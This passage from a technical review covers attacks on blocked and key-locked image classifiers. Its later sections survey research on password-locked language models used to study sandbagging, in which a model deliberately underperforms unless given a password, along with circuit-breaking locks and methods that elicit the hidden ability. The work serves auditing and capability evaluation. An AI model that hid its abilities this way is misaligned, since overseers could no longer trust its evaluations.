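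The design of the block seems to matter too. The original NTL method, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain all push the loss on blocked images as high as they can. H-NTL and SOPHON instead train the network towards a definite wrong output. The two groups responded differently:

- PLUE was the best attack on all three methods that maximise the loss, while AdaContrast and DIFO either ruined those models or roughly halved CUPI-domain's authorised accuracy.
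- SHOT and DIFO both did better than PLUE against H-NTL and SOPHON, and no attack ruined either model.

Maximising a loss can drive the logits to extremes, which could make later training either ineffective or destructive. Extreme confidence would also conflict with the design of SHOT, AdaContrast and PLUE, whose own starting models were trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. But five blocking methods with one reported result per attack are too few to establish the pattern, and CUTI-domain is an exception to it. CUTI-domain had the most extreme logits in the diagnostic study, yet it lost the most accuracy points to PLUE.

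PLUE and AdaContrast are the most useful methods to compare because they have so much in common, yet against CUTI-domain PLUE reached 63.8% and AdaContrast 10.0%. PLUE's weighting is unlikely to explain the gap, since neighbours in a collapsed model agree and every image gets nearly full weight. Its "not this class" labels are a more likely cause. Suppose the spread term has lowered an image's probability of "truck" to 0.5 and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes, while its neighbours are still labelled "truck". AdaContrast's loss pulls the truck logit back up with a gradient of 0.5. PLUE's loss only lowers one of the other classes, which raises the truck logit with a gradient of about 0.03. This pull is about 17 times weaker, so PLUE does less to keep the model at its single answer.

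Litrico and colleagues tested this difference on an ordinary VisDA model. PLUE scored 83.0% with the usual labels and 90.0% with "not" labels. Repeating the comparison on a blocked model would test the conjecture directly.

DIFO's failures may have a similar cause. When a model always gives the same answer, its predictions share no information with CLIP's, whatever the prompts. The step that adjusts CLIP then has no useful signal, and the step that trains the model starts with almost no gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because H-NTL's model also started at chance and DIFO raised it to 42.1%.

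When DIFO succeeds, what the model learned may have come from CLIP. An attacker who has CLIP could also use it to label the STL-10 images directly. Tang and colleagues found CLIP alone unsatisfactory on their adaptation tasks, but on ten everyday classes it would probably score well above 42.1%, which would make attacking the blocked model pointless. The evidence against H-NTL doesn't depend on CLIP, though, because SHOT reached 41.9% without it.

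### Choosing an attack without labels

Hong and colleagues identified the best attack on each model by checking its answers against the true labels, which this attacker lacks. Averaged over the five blocking methods, the best attack reached 51.8%, PLUE alone 44.3%, and an attack picked at random 26.7%. The lack of labels also makes it difficult to tune an attack's settings. Chen and colleagues remark that research on adaptation often neglects this problem, and they gave the three parts of AdaContrast's loss equal weight without tuning.

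An attacker could still rule out most of the failures. The simplest check is to count the predicted labels on blocked images, because a model that still predicts "truck" for nearly all of them has not recovered. An attacker with a few labelled authorised images could also use them to detect a ruined network, but not an attack that did nothing, such as SHOT against CUPI-domain, which left authorised accuracy at 85.8% and blocked accuracy at 11.3%.

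Comparing the adapted models with each other also helps. If two of them disagree on 60% of the images, at least one is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 60%. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two collapsed models that label every image "truck" agree perfectly.

The most reliable way for an attacker to compare these methods is to label a small sample by hand. With 100 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points, which is small enough to distinguish PLUE's 63.8% against CUTI-domain from SHOT's 34.7%. Labelling 100 images of everyday objects would take a few minutes. Medical scans would need an expert, but the expert would label far fewer images than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

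### What success without labels shows

Without labels, PLUE reached 63.8% against CUTI-domain and 52.8% against the original NTL method. Fine-tuning on labelled blocked images reached only 15.9% and 37.8%, which is further evidence that the benchmark's labelled attacks were poorly tuned.

PLUE's results are also better evidence of a hidden ability than results from fine-tuning on labels. A network can learn from unlabelled images that certain pictures belong together, but not that the group is called "horse". If training had sorted STL-10 into ten perfect groups and named them at random, the expected accuracy would be 10%. To reach 52.8%, the network must have kept some connection between STL-10 horses and its "horse" output. That connection probably comes from the authorised task, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 model has it too, but blocking did not erase it.

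A new last layer recovered almost nothing from the NTL model, so the surviving information is probably in earlier layers, which PLUE also retrains. Applying PLUE to a network that never learned the ten classes would show how much accuracy the procedure can produce by itself, which should be near chance.

Combining attacks might work even better. Someone with a few authorised images could first run TransNTL, which would restore a range of predictions, and then adapt the resulting model with SHOT or PLUE. Those two methods would then start from a model much like the ones they were designed for. NTLBench tests each attack only separately.

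### Adaptation can preserve unwanted classes

Adaptation can also carry over abilities that a model's new user is not supposed to have. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (April 2026) studied models adapted to a domain whose images leave out some of the original classes. In their example, someone adapts a land-use classifier to a new region, where it must not recognise airports. The adapted classifier may still recognise them, even though its new training images contain none.

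They left three classes out of the adaptation data and then tested the adapted models on images of those classes from the new domain.

| Dataset | Classes in the adaptation data | Missing classes | Missing classes, with their removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 75.8% | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| Office-31 | 76.8% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| DomainNet-126 | 67.7% | 38.7% | 0.0% |

The first two columns of figures come from a recent adaptation method called SF(DA)². SHOT also preserved the missing classes, with accuracies of 24.7%, 68.0% and 39.6%. These results show that a model can still recognise a class in a new domain after adaptation, even when the images used for adaptation contain no examples of that class. They do not show adaptation breaking a protection, because nobody had blocked or removed these classes beforehand. If blocked models behave the same way, an attacker who collects images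 of only some classes might recover the others as well.

To remove the missing classes, Devalapally and colleagues generate artificial images that the model confidently assigns to those classes, and train the model to give other answers for them while it adapts. If the model gives such an image probabilities of 0.80 for "airport", 0.15 for "industrial" and 0.05 for "residential", the new targets are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell by at most about two points. Several existing unlearning methods either left much of the model's ability to recognise the missing classes or reduced accuracy on the others far more. One method reduced accuracy on the missing Office-Home classes to 0.0%, but also reduced accuracy on the others to 35.0%.

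The zeros describe the model's answers straight after removal, so an owner would also need to test whether further training brings the airports back.

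## Models locked by a key or a password

To judge an attack on a blocked model, researchers have to estimate how well the model could have done, usually from an ordinary model trained separately. They have less to estimate with a locked model, because its owner can enter the key and measure how well the same weights perform. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use the unlocked accuracy, rather than an ordinary model's, as the ceiling when they score an attack. Their score measures how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy the attack closes.

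A locked model's weights contained the hidden ability before the attack, whereas this is uncertain for a blocked model. Training on labelled examples can still teach the locked model something new, but this matters less when the attacker uses few examples.

Someone without the secret has three ways around it.

| Route | What the attacker does | What it needs | Does a longer key prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
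| Guessing the key | Tries whole keys, or works the key out piece by piece | A way to tell whether a guess helps | Only if a partly correct key works no better than a wrong one |
| Replacing the key | Trains new values to take the place of those the key supplied | The weights and some labelled data | No |
| Training the lock away | Fine-tunes the model to work without the key | The weights and some correct answers, or a way to check answers | No |

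### How a key enters an image classifier

In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) introduced passports to settle disputes over stolen networks. They had found that a thief could forge a second watermark for a network, in one case in about 50 seconds, and then claim to be the owner. The forgery was easy because the network worked equally well whichever watermark the claimant presented. Passports instead make the network's accuracy depend on the secret the claimant presents.

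Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which bring each internal feature to a standard range, multiply it by a scale γ and add a shift β:

output = γ × normalised feature + β

An ordinary network stores γ and β with its other weights. A passport network computes them from the secret passport s and the weights W of the preceding convolutional layer:

γ = average of (W ∗ s_γ), β = average of (W ∗ s_β)

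Here ∗ is convolution, the same operation the layer applies to images. Training also forces the signs of the scale factors to encode the owner's signature, one bit per factor.

Suppose a normalised feature has the value 2. If the real passport gives a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.5, the output is 3.5. If a forged passport gives a scale of −1.5 and the same shift, the output is −2.5, which the ReLU that usually follows sets to zero. The later layers then receive nothing from a feature they rely on. With hundreds of features affected in several layers, the network can no longer recognise much.

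Other designs put the key in the hardware. According to *RBNN* (2021), a 2020 scheme by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava makes an internal neuron's output depend on both its input and a key held in the chip. The network is also trained with the key, so the weights suit only a device that has it, according to *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). *Older and Wiser* (2024) says the scheme modifies the chip's multiply-and-accumulate units, the circuits that do most of a network's arithmetic. A thief who copies the weights to an ordinary computer therefore runs a different calculation from the one the network learned.

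*Deep-Lock* (2020) locks the model with components borrowed from encryption and needs no special chip. With a wrong master key, the model gives random answers. The paper reports that the lock withstood fine-tuning.

### Replacing a passport

An attacker needs only scale and shift values that work, not the passport itself. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has all the weights except the passport, and normally at most 10% of the labelled training images. The passport layers are easy to find because their scale and shift values are missing. The attacker replaces them with ordinary normalisation layers, sets every scale to 1 and every shift to 0, and then trains only these values.

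One obstacle is that scale factors rarely change sign during training, so a factor that starts at 1 is unlikely to reach −1.5. Chen and colleagues therefore pass all the factors of a layer through a small helper network B before use:

γ′ = γ + B(γ)

The helper does not take images as input, so its output is a fixed list of numbers once training ends. The attacker can store these numbers and discard the helper. The helper only makes good values easier to reach during training, without extending what the classifier can compute.

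| Data and network | Accuracy with the real passport | Attacker's labelled images | Scale and shift trained directly | With the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 90.2% | 5,000 (10%) | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 90.2% | 1,000 (2%) | 64.8% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 5,000 (10%) | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 1,000 (2%) | 53.9% | 70.1% |
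| Caltech-256, ResNet-18, 5 passport layers | 54.3% | 10% | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | 55.4% | 10% | 24.9% | 47.9% |

According to the abstract, the loss is less than two points with under 10% of the data, but it was larger in some tests. On Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object, the loss was 7.6 points with ten passport layers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers lost 2.7 points. More passport layers seem to make the attack harder, but they never came close to stopping it in these tests.

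The attack also works with images that the owner did not train on. Chen and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave the attacker the other 10,000. The network scored 93.1% with its real passport and 92.2% with the attacker's substitute, or 85.7% when the attacker had only 2,000 of those images. Over 90% of the substitute's signs differed from the owner's signature, so a thief could present it as their own passport, which undermines the ownership proof as well as the lock.

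The results do not include a network trained from scratch on the same images, so they do not show exactly how much the stolen weights helped the attacker. With 1,000 images the advantage must be large, since the attacker changes only a tiny part of the network and the rest comes from the owner's training. Chen and colleagues suggest placing the passport layers at secret, random positions as a remedy, but they do not test it.

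### Guessing a key

Trying every key soon becomes impractical as the key gets longer. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. But a long key protects the model only if the attacker has to get the whole key right at once.

*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack that recovers a key one bit at a time. The key comes from a PUF, or physically unclonable function, which derives it from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Each key bit determines whether certain columns of the network's weights are swapped. The attacker tries both values of a bit, measures the network's accuracy over many classifications and keeps the better value. This works because a correct bit improves the accuracy slightly even while other bits are wrong. A 128-bit key takes at most 256 comparisons, and that number grows in proportion to the key's length.

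In tests on 100 encrypted networks, the attack recovered 85% of the key within a couple of minutes and raised accuracy to as much as 93%, compared with the original 96%. The key bits that were still wrong evidently reduced accuracy only slightly.

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) locks image models using a short text instruction as the key. The owner picks an instruction such as "with oil pastel" and has a public image editor apply it to 95% of the training images, which keep their correct labels. The remaining 5% stay unedited but get a wrong label, usually an extra, meaningless class. The trained model works on images edited the same way and fails on unedited ones. It is in effect a blocked model with an authorised domain that the owner invented.

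With this lock, a model trained on photographs of 37 pet breeds scored 92.1% on edited images and 15.1% on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 98.0% and 0.0%. Gao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the editor and its settings but not the instruction:

| What the attacker tries | Accuracy | Accuracy if the owner also customised the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Random instructions | 62.8% | 6.5% |
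| Instructions that GPT-4V suggests after seeing ten leaked edited images | 68.5% | 37.2% |

The results in the left-hand column suggest that the lock is less robust than Gao and colleagues say. On the pet photographs, random wrong instructions closed roughly 60% of the gap. These results are averages over several guesses, and an attacker with a few labelled images could keep the best guess. A longer instruction would not necessarily be more secure, because many different instructions change an image in similar enough ways to open the lock.

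Customising the editor works much better because it adds a second secret. The owner loads a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes the editor's output. But Gao and colleagues recommend choosing the LoRA from public download sites, so a patient attacker could try the popular ones.

The main experiments leave out two simpler attacks, in which the attacker ignores the extra class and takes the model's second choice, or fine-tunes the model on ordinary images with correct labels. Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning without the private training data would be difficult because the model learned from images so different from ordinary ones. The attacks on blocked models make this doubtful. Someone with leaked edited images could also train a translator, as JailNTL does, to reproduce the edit without knowing the instruction. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative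 AI* (2026) counts ModelLock among a still small number of locking methods, which may be why such tests are scarce.

### Training the lock away

*SpanKey* (2026) proposes a lock and also reports the clearest fine-tuning result against an image classifier. The locked network has an additional "reject" output for inputs without a valid key. The attacker deletes that output and fine-tunes the network on a few labelled images for ten epochs, without knowing anything about the key or where it enters the network.

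| Labelled images | Only the last layer trained | All weights trained | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Training the last layer alone was enough, so the earlier layers must have been computing useful features without the key. The comparison with training from scratch makes this convincing, since 50 images could not have taught the network so much. Someone with 50 labelled images gains 33 points by starting from the stolen network instead of from scratch, while someone with 5,000 gains only about two points.

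*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) describes a lock made of a detector, which looks for a trigger patch in the image, and a disruptor, which spoils the model's output when the patch is missing. The designers prove that the detector survives sufficiently small changes to the weights, and they expect normal fine-tuning to stay within that limit. However, an attacker trying to remove the lock has no reason to keep the changes small, and the proof does not cover larger ones.

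Fine-tuning can also break a lock by accident. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that many key-based schemes assume the weights stay fixed after release, so the lock weakens when the owner updates the model. The paper proposes a lock that survives the owner's fine-tuning and reports that accuracy without the key stays close to random.

Locks that scramble the weights, such as *Deep-Lock*, should resist fine-tuning better than SpanKey does, because the scrambled weights are of little use to an attacker without the key. If the scrambling is thorough, fine-tuning them is no better than training from scratch. The model is then vulnerable mainly while it is in use, when the device must hold the unscrambled weights or the key.

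### Password-locked language models

Researchers lock language models mainly to study hidden abilities rather than to protect property. A model might perform badly in a safety test even though it can do the task, which is called sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fine-tuning would reveal such an ability, using models built to hide one.

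They trained each model on two sets of answers to the same kind of problem, and it learned to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker language model when it did not. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the examples without the password had another sentence in its place, so that the model would respond only to the password.

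The attacker, who never learns the password, fine-tunes the locked model on problems presented without it, paired with good answers from another source, such as GPT-4.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Result of fine-tuning on good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to the performance with the password, often mostly recovered from one example |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the performance with the password, often mostly recovered from one example |
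| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | Large improvement from few examples, but clearly below the performance with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Close to the performance with the password, but only after a few hundred examples |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single-letter answer shows the model less about what kind of answer to give than a worked solution does. The incomplete recovery on code explanations seems to come from the examples, since recovery was almost complete when Greenblatt and colleagues used explanations written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

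The quality of the answers limited recovery in other cases too. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password, and more examples did not help. Someone who cannot produce good answers may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

An attacker who can only check answers can use expert iteration instead. The model answers 640 problems, the attacker fine-tunes it on the best 64 answers, and the process repeats. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves the problems, so the attacker had hardly any correct answers to train on.

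In one experiment where each domain had its own password, fine-tuning on 512 examples from one domain usually unlocked the others as well, although this varied on MMLU. Several passwords therefore offer little more protection than one. The model seems to learn a general tendency to answer badly, which fine-tuning removes.

All these locks came from fine-tuning an already capable model, which may change it only shallowly. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Networks that learned the task and the lock together from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked after learning the task, but the number was still fairly small.

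### Hardened locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues supplemented the password lock with a second form of training called circuit-breaking. This trains the model so that, when the password is missing, the internal states in its middle layers move away from their normal values, to disrupt the computation itself rather than only the choice of answer.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested both kinds of lock. On eleven models with ordinary password locks and 1.5 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning recovered 90–103% of the gap on school science questions. On a circuit-broken model they built, none of their methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four points of the original. Removing the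 adapter that held the circuit-breaking weights left only the ordinary password lock, so an owner who relies on this defence should not ship the adapter as a separate file.

Three months later, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They attacked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had designed, using two versions of Mistral. The table shows accuracy after each attack.

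| Attack | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
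| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows their own method. It looks for attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. It then trains a small correction for only those heads, without using the password.

The low fine-tuning scores on the password locks reflect the quality of the fine-tuning more than the strength of the locks. Putting five examples in the prompt worked far better, and training on correct answers should be able to work at least as well. On the base model, the score also had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. A score of 17.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some models may not have been giving answers in the right form. Too few examples could explain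 the low scores, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues compared numbers of examples as small as four and sixteen in related tests.

The two papers also report conflicting results for hardened locks, but the results come from fine-tuning different models. For one of the circuit-broken models, supplying the start of the answer recovered more performance than any form of training did. Circuit-breaking can evidently make a lock much harder to open, but its strength varies so much between models that neither the 19% nor the 58.4% should be taken as typical of the method.

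### What the lock looks like inside

Locked models also let researchers compare the same weights in both states. Le and colleagues recorded the internal activations of password-locked models with and without the password and found the direction v in which the averages differed most directly. Their attack, reference-grafting, leaves the weights alone and sets the activation h to its unlocked value t along that direction:

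h → h − (h · v) v + t v

Applying this in five layers recovered 94–101% of the gap on the eleven models. In one small model, the position along v was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Moving the position upwards left accuracy low until around +31, where it rose steeply and then levelled off. An ordinary password lock therefore behaves much like a switch with a threshold. This is direct evidence of a learned override, which the diagnostic studies of blocked models could only infer.

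Grafting needs a sample of the unlocked behaviour, so it suits an auditor better than a thief. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough. Recordings from school science questions unlocked about 90% of a model's hidden knowledge of hazardous topics, but recovery fell to about 28% without any use of the password.

On circuit-broken models, grafting failed or produced incoherent text. In one model, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, but 35% when they required coherent text. Tan and colleagues got past this lock on three models by storing the internal trace that the password leaves in the attention layers and inserting it into prompts without the password. They report full recovery that depended surprisingly little on the password's exact content. The method starts from a password prompt, so it shows that the ability survives circuit-breaking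 but not how an outsider would reach it.

### How far the comparison with blocked models goes

Attackers needed far fewer examples to unlock password-locked models than to restore most blocked models. One worked solution often restored most of a language model's ability, whereas about 1,000 labelled images only partly restored the original NTL model in NTLBench. One likely reason is that password-lock training must preserve the full ability in the model's weights for the owner to use, while NTL training doesn't have to preserve ability on the blocked domain.

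Successful attacks on locked models therefore show that fine-tuning can expose an ability that is present, but they do not show that a blocked model has such an ability. Patch-based authorisation would allow a closer comparison, because the model's performance on the same image with the patch shows what it can do. However, the TransNTL experiments used an ordinary model as the upper bound.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that training may recover abilities more easily from password-locked language models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their locked models had been trained specifically to give the good answers, which may have made those answers easier to elicit than a naturally hidden ability would be.
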